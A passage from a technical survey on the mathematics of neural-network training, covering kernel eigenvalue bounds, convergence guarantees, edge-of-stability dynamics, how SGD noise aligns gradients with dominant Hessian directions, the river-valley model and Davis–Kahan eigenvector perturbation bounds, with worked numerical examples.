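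This guarantee can hold even when the Fisher matrix has millions of zero eigenvalues. For squared error, K and the sum form of the Fisher matrix, JᵀJ, differ in size but have the same non-zero eigenvalues. In the earlier classifier with 11 million weights, K has only 500,000 rows, so it can have full rank even though at least 10.5 million eigenvalues of JᵀJ are zero. The gradient Jᵀr has no component along the corresponding eigenvectors, so training never moves the weights in those directions. This does not slow training, because reducing the loss does not require movement along them.

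When a network has fewer weights than training outputs, K must have some zero eigenvalues, so there are patterns of residuals that no change in the weights can remove to first order.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A loss whose minimum is zero satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in a region if, for some positive constant c,

½‖∇L‖² ≥ cL

throughout it. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is small, which rules out saddles and poor local minima but allows a whole surface of perfect fits. For squared error, ‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr, which is at least λmin‖r‖², or 2λmin·L. The condition therefore holds with c = λmin wherever K has full rank. If η is small enough, a step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖², and so by at least ηcL, which gives

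L(t) ≤ (1 − ηc)^t L(0).

MacDonald and Vidal (2026) point out in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* that, at a perfect fit where K has full rank, the Hessian's eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the directions along the surface of solutions. The argument does not require convexity.

In the product model with output a·b and target 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)² and the kernel is the single number a² + b². At a = b = 1 the kernel is 2, although one Fisher eigenvalue is zero. At the origin the kernel is 0, and gradient descent is stuck at a loss of ½. A convergence guarantee therefore requires showing that training stays where the kernel's λmin is well above zero.

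Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, state a typical theorem from earlier work: if the width is at least of order 1/λmin², gradient descent with a suitable constant step size η converges to a global minimum, and the loss after t steps is at most (1 − ηλmin)^t times its initial value. Proofs of this kind usually show that a lower bound on λmin and a limit on how far the weights move sustain each other. While λmin stays above, for example, half its initial value, the loss falls geometrically, which limits the total distance the weights travel. In a wide network, the second derivatives of the outputs are small, so K barely changes over that distance and λmin stays above half its initial value.

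Existing proofs require unrealistically wide networks. For deep networks scaled in the standard way, they need a width of order n², where n is the number of training examples, according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026). With 50,000 images and a constant factor of 1, that is 2.5 billion units per layer.

### How small can the smallest kernel eigenvalue be?

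Two nearly identical inputs have nearly identical gradients, which makes two rows of K almost equal and λmin almost zero. Marreddy and Liu calculate λmin for two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle φ, in an infinitely wide ReLU network with D hidden layers. When K is scaled so that its diagonal entries are 1, λmin is about Dφ/(2π). For five hidden layers and an angle of 0.1 radians, it is about 0.08. It grows with depth because each ReLU layer pushes the gradients of nearby inputs further apart.

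Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, prove bounds on λmin for inputs on a sphere without assuming anything about their distribution. If every input is at least a distance δ from every other input and from that input's opposite point, then a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer has λmin of at least order δ²/d³ with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. λmin is also at most of the order of the distance between the closest pair. In the two-input calculation, λmin is proportional to the angle between the inputs, which matches the upper bound. The lower bound may therefore be loose, or some arrangements of many points may give a smaller λmin than a single close pair does.

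For inputs spread at random over the sphere, the bounds on λmin become n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)). With 10,000 inputs in three dimensions, λmin is between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 101 dimensions, the range is 0.69 to 0.83. Neither range applies directly to real images, which have thousands of pixels but are not distributed like random points on a sphere. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) note in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the separation between inputs can shrink as a dataset grows, which moves λmin closer to zero.

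Tsipory and colleagues give the newest bound for deep networks. For smooth activation functions and standard scaling, λmin at initialisation is at least a constant times mλ₁, where m is the width and λ₁ depends only on the inputs and the first layer. The width has to exceed n/λ₁ by logarithmic factors. Banerjee and colleagues gave a similar bound earlier, but its probability of failure fell only as a power of the width, whereas the new bound's falls exponentially. Near-duplicate inputs are still a problem because they make λ₁ small.

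Similar results exist for networks that solve differential equations. *On the extreme eigenvalues of the Gram Matrix in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the smallest and largest kernel eigenvalues of infinitely wide two-layer networks for the Poisson equation. Together, these bounds limit the condition number.

### When the kernel moves

These results all concern K at initialisation. Theorists call training "lazy" when K stays close to that initial value, but in ordinary training K often changes more, because networks change the features they compute. Large step sizes also produce behaviour that no fixed kernel can reproduce. Without a penalty on the weights, cross-entropy loss approaches its minimum only as the weights grow without limit, so K drifts.

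The term "lazy" can also overstate how little a network changes during training. St-Arnaud and colleagues found that in very wide ReLU networks each hidden unit's activation hardly moves, but the combined change across the last hidden layer does not vanish. The network's internal representation can therefore change somewhat even when the kernel is nearly constant.

A convergence proof can allow the kernel to change during training as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. Tsipory and colleagues prove such a result for continuous-time gradient descent with added random noise and a small weight penalty. They bound the probability of a badly conditioned kernel under the initial distribution of the weights, then show that training cannot make this probability much larger. The expected loss falls exponentially to a floor that depends on the noise. For networks with one hidden layer,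 they also show that turning the noise off at a suitable time can bring the loss to zero with high probability.

In their experiments with such a network, the derivatives J turned well away from their initial direction during noisy training, while the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix of hidden activations stayed above zero. The theorem extends the guarantee to training that is not lazy, but it needs even more width than the theorems for lazy training, of order n³ for deep networks, so the guarantee is no closer to covering networks of practical size.

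### Why the worst-case rate misleads

The rate (1 − ηλmin)^t is exact only if all the initial error lies in the weakest mode. When Marreddy and Liu trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the loss fell quickly, while the curve guaranteed by this rate was almost flat.

Whole loss curves follow from how the eigenvalues and the initial error are spread over the modes. Let the k-th eigenvalue be k^(−s) and the initial squared error in the k-th mode k^(−q), with q above 1. After t steps,

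L(t) = ½ Σ k^(−q)·(1 − ηk^(−s))^(2t).

Modes with ηtk^(−s) well above 1 have almost vanished, and modes with it well below 1 have hardly changed. The boundary between them is at k of order (ηt)^(1/s). The loss that remains is roughly the sum of k^(−q) beyond this boundary, which is proportional to the boundary to the power 1 − q. The loss therefore falls as

t^(−(q−1)/s).

For s = q = 2, the loss falls as t^(−1/2), so a hundred times as many steps cut it tenfold. With η = 0.5 and 10,000 modes, the loss starts at 0.82 and is about 0.044 after 100 steps and 0.0044 after 10,000. The smallest eigenvalue is 10⁻⁸, so the worst-case rate guarantees a reduction of only 0.01% over those 10,000 steps. After about 100 million steps, the power law gives way to exponential decay at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue.

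If the initial error is spread equally over the 10,000 modes, as one would expect for random labels, gradient descent takes about 12 million steps to halve the loss, compared with one step when q = 2.

Marreddy and Liu measured how real labels and initial residuals are distributed across eigenvectors in convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The squared component along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to λ² for the labels and to λ for the initial residuals, except for the top few eigenvalues. In the notation above, the relation for the residuals means q = s. They prove that if this relation holds at the start of training, the loss of a sufficiently wide network stays close to a constant times the trace of (I − ηK)^(2t)K, which matched the measured curve well. For eigenvalues that fall as k^(−2), their bound on the training time again gives t^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic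 factor.

Marreddy and Liu's explanation is that similar inputs have similar labels. For two inputs separated by a small angle, the weak mode is the difference between the two residuals. Its eigenvalue λ is proportional to the angle, while the squared difference between the labels is at most proportional to the angle squared, and so to λ². This is only an upper limit, since the two labels could be equal. Marreddy and Liu suggest that the initial network is also smooth in this sense, but then the squared difference between the residuals would also be at most proportional to λ², so the observed scaling with λ is still unexplained.

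The measurements also come from batches of 100 images, which cannot show the weakest modes of the full training set. Although the smallest eigenvalue no longer sets the rate in their theorem, it still determines the required width, which grows as λmin^−34 for five hidden layers.

### Smooth functions first

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the modes are waves, and higher-frequency waves have smaller eigenvalues. *Condition Numbers and Eigenvalue Spectra of Shallow Networks on Spheres* (Liu, Mao and Xu, 2025) cites a decay of k^(−(d+1)/d) for residual ReLU networks, where d is the dimension of the sphere's surface. On a circle d is 1, so the eigenvalues fall as k^(−2), and a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn. Researchers call this preference for slowly varying functions spectral bias. If the target jumps between two values on the circle,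 the squared amplitudes of its waves also fall as k^(−2), so the case s = q = 2 approximately describes a wide ReLU network learning a step.

Liu and colleagues also calculate the full spectrum of a simpler model, a ReLU network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. If the hidden units' fixed weights are evenly spread, the condition number grows as N^((d+3)/d), where N is the number of units. On an ordinary sphere, with d = 2, a thousand units give a condition number of around 30 million, ignoring constants. For sufficiently smooth targets, the squared approximation error falls at the same rate as the condition number rises, so a more accurate network of this type is proportionally harder to train.

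Stopping gradient descent early leaves weak directions partly unlearned, much as weight decay does. Starting from zero with step size η, gradient descent covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t of the distance to the least-squares estimate in t steps along a direction with eigenvalue λ. Weight decay of strength γ keeps a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of that estimate. For weak directions, the two fractions are nearly equal when γ = 1/(ηt).

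In the two-weight regression, 10,000 steps at η = 0.01 correspond to weight decay with γ = 0.01, the value used in the earlier example. Stopping there leaves w2 at 63% of its least-squares value, compared with 50% under weight decay. Like weight decay, early stopping helps if the true w2 is small and hurts if it is large. With 10,000 observations, the typical error falls from 0.1 to 0.066 for a true w2 of 0.05, but rises to 1.8 for a true w2 of 5.

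### The edge of stability

The limit η < 2/λmax assumes that the curvature is constant. A network's curvature changes during training, and gradient descent on the full training set often raises the largest Hessian eigenvalue, called the sharpness, to about 2/η. The sharpness then hovers around this value while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

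The product model shows how the step size can determine the curvature of the fit that gradient descent reaches. Every point with ab = 1 is a perfect fit, with sharpness a² + b². At η = 0.5 the sharpness limit is 4, so gradient descent cannot settle at a = 2 and b = 0.5, where the sharpness is 4.25. If it starts nearby, at a = 2.1 and b = 0.5, the product ab swings above and below 1 by growing amounts, and by step 11 the loss is about 120 times its initial value. The swings also shrink a, and the weights settle near a = 1.74 and b = 0.57, where the sharpness is 3.4. With infinitely small steps, the same starting point leads to a fit with a sharpness of 4.6.

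The largest eigenvalue of a trained network, λmax, depends partly on the step size η used in training, so two published values are hard to compare without knowing the step sizes. At the edge of stability, η is about 2/λmax, and the error along a direction with a small eigenvalue λ takes about λmax/(2λ) steps to shrink by a factor of e. A smaller step size does not reduce this number of steps if λmax rises to the new limit of 2/η.

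MacDonald and Vidal prove how gradient descent behaves near the flattest solutions for squared error with any number of outputs, under geometric conditions that products of weight matrices can satisfy. In the product model, the flattest solution with positive weights is a = b = 1. Its sharpness is 2, so the critical step size is 1.

- Below it, training near this solution converges exponentially, but generally to a fit that is not the flattest.
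- At exactly 1, it approaches the flattest fit, at the slower rate of a power law.
- Slightly above 1, it ends up jumping between two points on either side of the flattest fit.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, explains why the sharpness hovers instead of running away. The simplest example has the loss

½(y + ζx)x² − ε(x + y),

where ε is small and ζ is a constant. Near x = 0, the sharpness is y. Each step changes y by η(ε − x²/2), so while x is small, y creeps upwards. Once y passes 2/η, x starts to flip sign and grow. When x² exceeds 2ε, y falls again, which brings the sharpness back below the limit and lets the oscillation die down. Then y rises once more. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 6.7, and the turn comes when x reaches about 0.14. Berthier calculates that these cycles fade if ζ² is above 2/9 and slowly grow if it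 is below.

The training path is much simpler when averaged over the oscillations. Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this averaged path, which they called the central flow, follows gradient flow but never enters the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. They found that it matched the averaged training of many networks, but their derivation was heuristic. Berthier derives the central flow for a loss that consists of a steep valley plus a weak slope of strength ε along its floor. The weights oscillate from one step to the next, the sharpness cycles over about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. As ε goes to zero, the drift becomes the central flow. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, the oscillations counteract further increases, and their average squared size adjusts so that the sharpness stays at 2/η.

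Berthier's derivation matches terms of the same order in ε but does not prove convergence. It also assumes that the averaged path stays in the stable region, and Berthier points to artificial examples where this fails. Two other descriptions from 2026, rod flow and edge flow, track both the drift and the cycles in the sharpness, which the central flow averages out.

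## Which directions lower the loss in actual training

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent removes the error along strong directions first, so later progress must come from weaker ones. Early measurements on real networks seemed to contradict this. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. At points during training, they computed the gradient on the whole training set and measured how much of its squared length lay along the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. The share was small at first but soon rose close to 1, in networks ranging from a small fully connected one to ResNet-18.

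A step of size η against the gradient g lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of g lies along ten eigenvectors, a step along those ten alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in the subspace these eigenvectors span. They suggested testing this by restricting steps to that subspace, but did not run the test.

They also considered an argument for the opposite conclusion, that the gradient's components along high-curvature directions should die out first, leaving the gradient in the bulk. They rejected it partly because they assumed the bulk directions were exactly flat, as in the simplest version of their solvable example.

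### Removing part of each update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the missing test. Let P be the projection onto the top k Hessian eigenvectors, which they call the dominant subspace, and let g now be the gradient on one batch. They compared ordinary SGD with two variants:

- Dom-SGD takes the step −ηPg, which keeps only the dominant part.
- Bulk-SGD takes the step −η(I − P)g, which removes it.

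They trained three small networks with squared error and batches of 50: a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. k was therefore 10 for the image tasks and 2 for SST2. They measured alignment as the length of the full gradient's dominant part divided by the full gradient's length, and switched from SGD to a variant once a moving average of this ratio passed 0.95. At that point the dominant part holds 90% of the squared length, so Dom-SGD should keep 90% of the progress and Bulk-SGD 10% if the first-order argument holds.

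Dom-SGD stopped lowering the loss and eventually raised it slowly, while Bulk-SGD lowered it as effectively as SGD. The networks still had room to improve, since training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy and with two standard architectures, VGG11 and ResNet8.

The alignment came from batch noise. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set, the ratio fell to nearly 0 almost at once, and it jumped back to nearly 1 when they switched from full-batch descent to SGD. Larger batches also weakened the alignment, and adding artificial noise strengthened it. Yet SGD and full-batch descent followed nearly the same path through weight space. Without noise, the gradient does end up in the bulk, as predicted by the argument that Gur-Ari and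 colleagues rejected.

This holds for small step sizes. At the edge of stability, full-batch gradients also align with the dominant subspace because the weights oscillate along it, but steps restricted to that subspace still fail to lower the loss.

### How noise turns the gradient

A loss with two weights is enough to reproduce most of this. Song and colleagues use

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²),

with eigenvalues 1,000 and 1. To imitate batches, each step follows the gradient of either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, picked at random, so the noise averages to zero. With a step size of 0.0001, one step gives

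x → 0.9x ∓ 0.01y,
y → 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x.

Without noise, x would shrink by 10% per step. But noise also pushes x by 0.01y in one direction or the other at each step, and the two effects balance when x is typically about 0.023y from the valley floor at x = 0. This distance is very small, but the curvature along x is 1,000, so the slope along x is about 23y, while the slope along y is only y. The gradient therefore points almost exactly along x, with a typical alignment of 0.999.

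The slope along x produces no net decrease in the loss. To first order, movement along x lowers the loss by an average of 0.0526y² per step, but the second-order term, ½ · 1000 times the squared change in x, raises it by the same amount, mostly because of the noise. Along y, the first-order gain is only 0.0001y², but the second-order term is about 3,000 times smaller than that, so almost all of the gain remains. All the net progress therefore comes from the y direction, which holds 0.2% of the gradient's squared length.

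Song and colleagues had expected Dom-SGD to work partly because SGD's loss fell almost steadily, which suggested that the first-order term was much larger than the second-order term. In this example the loss also falls steadily on average, but the first-order term is only 0.2% larger.

If the noise stops, the slope along x falls below the slope along y within about 30 steps, which matches the sudden loss of alignment in the MNIST network. Dom-SGD moves only x, so it makes no progress on y. The example fits Bulk-SGD less well. Freezing x at a typical value permanently leaves about a third of the loss, whereas Bulk-SGD kept up with SGD in the real networks. This may be because a network's top eigenvectors turn as its weights move, so a displacement need not stay in the dominant subspace.

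Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, work out which step sizes help on a quadratic loss with any number of weights. For a single eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, at distance c from the minimum and with gradient noise of variance κ², their condition for a step to lower the expected loss is

η < 2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²).

In the two-weight example, with x at its typical distance, the limit is 0.0001 for x, which is the step size in use, and about 0.32 for y. Any step size between these values raises the loss along x and lowers it along y. Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists unless the alignment is extremely close to 1, and that this exception shrinks as the ratio of the smallest dominant eigenvalue to the largest bulk eigenvalue grows. The explanation applies only before the loss has converged, because near convergence c is small in the bulk too, and noise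 can cancel progress there as well.

They also calculate where the alignment settles. For small step sizes, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the dominant eigenvectors approaches the sum of λκ² over those eigenvectors divided by the same sum over all eigenvectors. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, this ratio is the dominant eigenvalues' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. In the earlier example of a random network of width 1,000, where ten eigenvalues of 1,000 make up half the total, the share would be ½. Alignment near 1 in such a network would require noise concentrated along strong directions. These limits assume that the number of dominant eigenvectors grows in proportion to the number of weights, which does not fit a network with ten outliers among hundreds of thousands of eigenvalues.

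### Momentum and Adam

Song and colleagues suggest that momentum and Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, work well because they enlarge the bulk part of each update. To test this, they defined an effective learning rate, or step size, for each subspace. This is the movement along the gradient's component in that subspace divided by the component's size. For plain gradient descent, it equals the nominal rate η in both subspaces. The averages below are from the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training, with a nominal rate of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

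| Method | MNIST network, dominant | MNIST network, bulk | Transformer, dominant | Transformer, bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0012 | 0.1005 | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.332 | 0.402 | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam | 0.036 | 0.730 | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

Momentum of 0.9 amplifies steady movement tenfold, which accounts for the value of 0.1005, while movements that change sign largely cancel. The evidence on Adam's separate step sizes is weaker, because without momentum they favoured the bulk by a factor of 14 in the transformer but only 1.2 in the MNIST network. Training was faster where the bulk rate was higher. Restricting either optimiser's updates to the dominant subspace again stopped the loss from falling.

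### Larger steps in the bulk

If strong directions limit the step size but progress comes from the others, separate step sizes should help. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, multiply the dominant part of each update by α and the bulk part by γ. They tried this on a transformer with 2 million weights, after 4,000 ordinary steps on SST2. Changing α between 0.1 and 3 hardly affected training speed, but larger values caused spikes in the loss. Raising γ to 3 made training much faster, but raising both to 3 made it diverge.

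With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, two image classifiers needed 50 passes through the data to match the test accuracy that tuned SGD with momentum reached in 200. One would expect this fourfold gain if the bulk steps alone determined training speed. The comparison excludes the computation needed to find the top eigenvectors with Lanczos, which Zhou and colleagues consider prohibitive for large models. Their less computationally demanding version applies principal component analysis to recent updates, where the strong directions stand out because movement along them keeps changing sign. It trained language models with 72 and 134 million weights about twice as fast as AdamW, the standard form of Adam.

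Removing the dominant part altogether is riskier. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) tested Bulk-SGD from the first step. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fully connected network reached 37.6–39.6% test accuracy with a step size of 0.01, compared with 39.7% for SGD. At larger step sizes, some runs diverged and accuracy fell as low as 18%. In the MNIST experiments, the largest Hessian eigenvalues levelled off under SGD but kept growing under Bulk-SGD. Curvature also grew in the directions that Bulk-SGD follows, so its updates eventually became unstable.

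The dominant directions are also useful at the start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to Dom-SGD after 30 steps, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD lowered it more slowly over the same steps. They also varied the step sizes in the dominant and bulk directions separately. Larger bulk steps gave lower training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from settings that gave more weight to the dominant directions.

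The split also appears in local SGD, where several workers each train alone for a few steps and then average their weights. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, used four workers and averaged every five steps. Training stalled or diverged when they kept only the dominant part of the averaged update, but it closely tracked the normal run when they kept only the bulk part.

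They also propose using the differences between workers to find the dominant subspace without computing a Hessian. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the variance of these differences after τ steps is proportional to

σ² · Σ (1 − ηλ)^(2q), with q running from 0 to τ − 1,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. For a stable step size the sum is *smaller* in strong directions, because curvature pulls the workers back together. The method therefore depends on σ² growing with λ. Dimlioglu and colleagues take this from earlier measurements, in which σ² grew roughly as a power of λ between 1 and 2. In their experiments the differences did capture a substantial part of the gradient's dominant component.

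### What counts as the bulk

Two other findings seem to conflict with these results. Yang and colleagues, who measured the log-uniform spectra, found that training happens mostly in the non-sloppy subspace of the Fisher matrix, where the eigenvalues are relatively large. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found that training fails when it is confined to what they call the bulk.

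Belrose and Scherlis differentiated through the whole training run of a small digit classifier to get the training Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much a small change in each initial weight changes each final weight. About 3,000 of its 4,810 singular values were extremely close to 1, so training left changes along those directions almost unaltered. They call these directions the bulk. Changes along the bulk hardly affected predictions on test digits but did affect predictions on white noise and on digits with inverted colours.

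Training restricted to a fixed set of directions was effective with about 300 directions when they were those with the smallest singular values, and with about 1,000 when they were those with the largest. When the directions were chosen for singular values closest to 1, training needed about 4,000, which is more than the bulk contains.

| Work | Set of directions | Approximate size | Role in training |
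|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | All except the top ten Hessian eigenvectors | 199,200 of 199,210 (MNIST network) | Enough for training once SGD has aligned |
| Yang and colleagues | Fisher eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues | 2,500 of 0.8 million, by their PAC-Bayes threshold | Contains most of the movement |
| Belrose and Scherlis | Singular values of the training Jacobian near 1 | 3,000 of 4,810 | Not enough for training |

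The findings are compatible because they concern very different sets of directions. If we add a third weight z, with curvature 0.000001, to the two-weight loss and train for 10,000 steps without noise, again with a step size of 0.0001, the error in x vanishes, while 37% of the error in y and 99.9999% of the error in z remain. These remaining fractions are also the singular values of the training Jacobian. Song and colleagues would assign both y and z to the bulk, whereas Belrose and Scherlis would assign only z. A threshold like that of Yang and colleagues could fall between y and z, which would make y non-sloppy. After the first steps, almost all the progress comes from y, and training z alone would barely lower the loss.

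Progress therefore often comes from outside the top few eigenvectors, but not necessarily from the weakest ones. After 10,000 steps in the power-law example with 10,000 modes and η = 0.5, about nine tenths of the per-step fall in the loss comes from modes between roughly the 50th and the 240th. The top ten contribute practically nothing, and the weakest 9,000 contribute less than 0.1%.

Training can also make progress in only a few dimensions without following the top Hessian eigenvectors. Song and colleagues mention earlier work that trained ResNet8 in a 15-dimensional subspace without losing test accuracy. That work found the subspace by principal component analysis of the weights along a training path. In the two-weight example, the same analysis would pick out a direction close to y, the weaker direction.

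### The river-valley model

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes the loss as a river at the bottom of a steep valley. SGD bounces between the hillsides because of noise while it slowly moves downstream. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a version with two weights:

loss = c(y) + ½a(y)x².

Here y is the position along the river, c(y) is the height of the riverbed, and a(y) is the steepness of the valley sides. If a is constant, the gradient noise has variance σ², and ηa is small, then noise and curvature balance at an average valley loss of about ησ²/4. This loss doesn't depend on a because a steeper valley confines x to a narrower range. If the riverbed has slope s, the river loss falls by ηs² per step. A larger step size therefore speeds up progress along the river but raises the valley loss.

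For example, let a = 1, σ² = 1 and s = 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, the valley adds about 0.026 to the loss and the river lowers it by 0.00001 per step. With a step size of 0.01, the figures are 0.0025 and 0.000001. The smaller step size gives the lower loss for about the first 2,600 steps, but after 10,000 steps the larger one has moved ten times as far along the river. Cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 at that point lowers the loss by 0.024 within a few hundred steps. Movement along the river at the larger step size would take 2,400 steps to lower it by the same amount.

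Language models are commonly trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the step size rises briefly, stays high for most of the run, and then falls at the end. The loss drops suddenly in this final phase. Under the river-valley model, this happens because smaller steps reduce the bouncing between the steep valley walls, which had hidden progress along the flatter river direction, and not because learning has sped up.

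Song and colleagues observed that Dom-SGD lowers the largest Hessian eigenvalue, while Bulk-SGD raises it faster than ordinary SGD does. Neither constant-curvature example captures this, but the same formula can explain it if a varies along the river. Away from the riverbed, the strong eigenvector is tilted towards y by about a′x/a, where a′ is the rate at which a changes with y. A dominant step therefore also changes y by about −ηa′x², which always leads towards a wider valley. Bulk-SGD omits this change and moves towards narrower valleys, which is consistent with the instability that Zakarin and Singh found. If the valley narrows downstream, Dom-SGD drifts upstream, which may be why its loss slowly rose.

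When the step size is small, momentum does little to improve the trade-off between speed along the river and valley loss. Setting μ = 0.9 increases both tenfold, as would a step size ten times larger. Song and colleagues likewise cite work that found only a marginal benefit from momentum when the learning rate is small and noise dominates. Momentum helps more when the valley's steepness limits the step size, because at μ = 0.9 the river speed can be up to 19 times higher before the bouncing becomes unstable.

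The model assumes that the valley floor is connected and descends, and that the valley's sides are much steeper than the river. Deng and colleagues note that the theory in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* describes SGD only near the river. The outliers are plausibly distinct steep directions, but a log-uniform spectrum has no clear division between steep and gentle directions below them. As training continues, the parameters converge along directions that were part of the river. These directions become part of the valley sides, and further progress comes from directions with weaker curvature.

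## What gaps between eigenvalues guarantee

Work on neural-network curvature uses "spectral gap" for at least three distances. For example, a Fisher matrix might have two outliers at 100.5 and 100, a bulk that runs from 50 down to 0.01, and many eigenvalues of exactly zero. The gap is then 0.5 between the two outliers, 50 between the outliers and the bulk, and 0.01 between the smallest positive eigenvalue and zero. The river-valley model requires a wide gap between the outliers and the bulk, and the exponential rate in the convergence theorem for gradient descent comes from the gap between the smallest positive eigenvalue and zero.

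### How far an estimated direction can turn

In practice one has an estimate F + E of the Fisher matrix, where E is the error. Let û be an eigenvector of the estimate with eigenvalue λ̂, and let uⱼ be a true eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ. Multiplying (F + E)û = λ̂û by uⱼᵀ and rearranging gives

uⱼᵀû = uⱼᵀEû / (λ̂ − λⱼ).

The left side is the amount of uⱼ in the estimated eigenvector. This amount is an error if uⱼ is not the direction we want, and it can be large when the two eigenvalues are close.

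The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 turns this into a bound for whole subspaces. The usual version measures the gap between true and estimated eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, use only the true eigenvalues, at the cost of a factor of 2. For the subspace of the d strongest eigenvectors, *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the form

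sin(largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces) ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ_d − λ_{d+1}),

where ‖E‖ is the largest eigenvalue of E in absolute value. For a group further down the spectrum, the gap is the distance to the nearest eigenvalue outside the group. Distances within the group do not matter.

Suppose ‖E‖ = 1. For the two outliers together, the gap is 50 and the sine is at most 0.04, so their subspace turns by at most 2.3°. For either outlier alone, the gap is 0.5 and the bound is 4, which gives no information because a sine never exceeds 1. An individual eigenvector can in fact turn by 90°. If the error lowers 100.5 by 0.3 and raises 100 by 0.3, the two eigenvalues swap order and the estimated top eigenvector is perpendicular to the true one, but the plane spanned by the two eigenvectors does not move. One can therefore estimate a cluster's subspace even when one cannot estimate its individual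 eigenvectors.

Eigenvalues are much easier to estimate than eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix moves by at most ‖E‖ regardless of the gaps, so the estimated outliers here lie between 99 and 101.5. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found a similar difference for a matrix that describes how a language model's activations change from layer to layer. For GPT-2 small, their theorem requires nine orders of magnitude fewer samples to guarantee the eigenvalues alone than to guarantee the eigenvectors as well.

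The Davis–Kahan bound allows for the worst possible error matrix E of a given size ‖E‖. According to *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025), guaranteeing 1% accuracy with that bound requires a gap of about 157‖E‖. The paper's new bound applies once the gap is 4‖E‖. Apart from constants and logarithms, it replaces ‖E‖/gap with ‖E‖/λ + x/gap, where x is the largest value of |uᵢᵀEuⱼ| among the leading eigenvectors. If E is a symmetric matrix of independent noise with variance 1 and a million rows, ‖E‖ is about 2,000, while a typical |uᵢᵀEuⱼ| is about 1. Random errors therefore seldom rotate an eigenvector as far as the worst-case error would.

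The sampling error of a Fisher matrix is random too, but it is larger along strong directions. If we average ggᵀ over n sampled gradients that are roughly normally distributed, uᵢᵀEuⱼ has a typical size of √(λᵢλⱼ/n). Dividing this by λᵢ − λⱼ gives the approximate angle by which sampling error mixes the two directions. For a given n, the angle depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues. Reducing it to 0.1 radians takes about 200 samples for eigenvalues of 100 and 50, but 4 million for 100.5 and 100. Neighbours in a log-uniform spectrum with 100 eigenvalues per factor of ten need about 190,000 samples at both the weak and strong ends, whereas rounding errors distort the weakest directions first.

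### When an outlier stands clear of the bulk

Looking at directions in pairs leaves out the combined effect of a large bulk. Each bulk direction may take only a tiny share of the estimated eigenvector, but there can be millions of them. In the simplest model, d directions have eigenvalue 1 and one direction has a larger eigenvalue ℓ. With n samples, the estimated bulk spreads up to (1 + √(d/n))², and the outlier separates from it only if

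ℓ > 1 + √(d/n).

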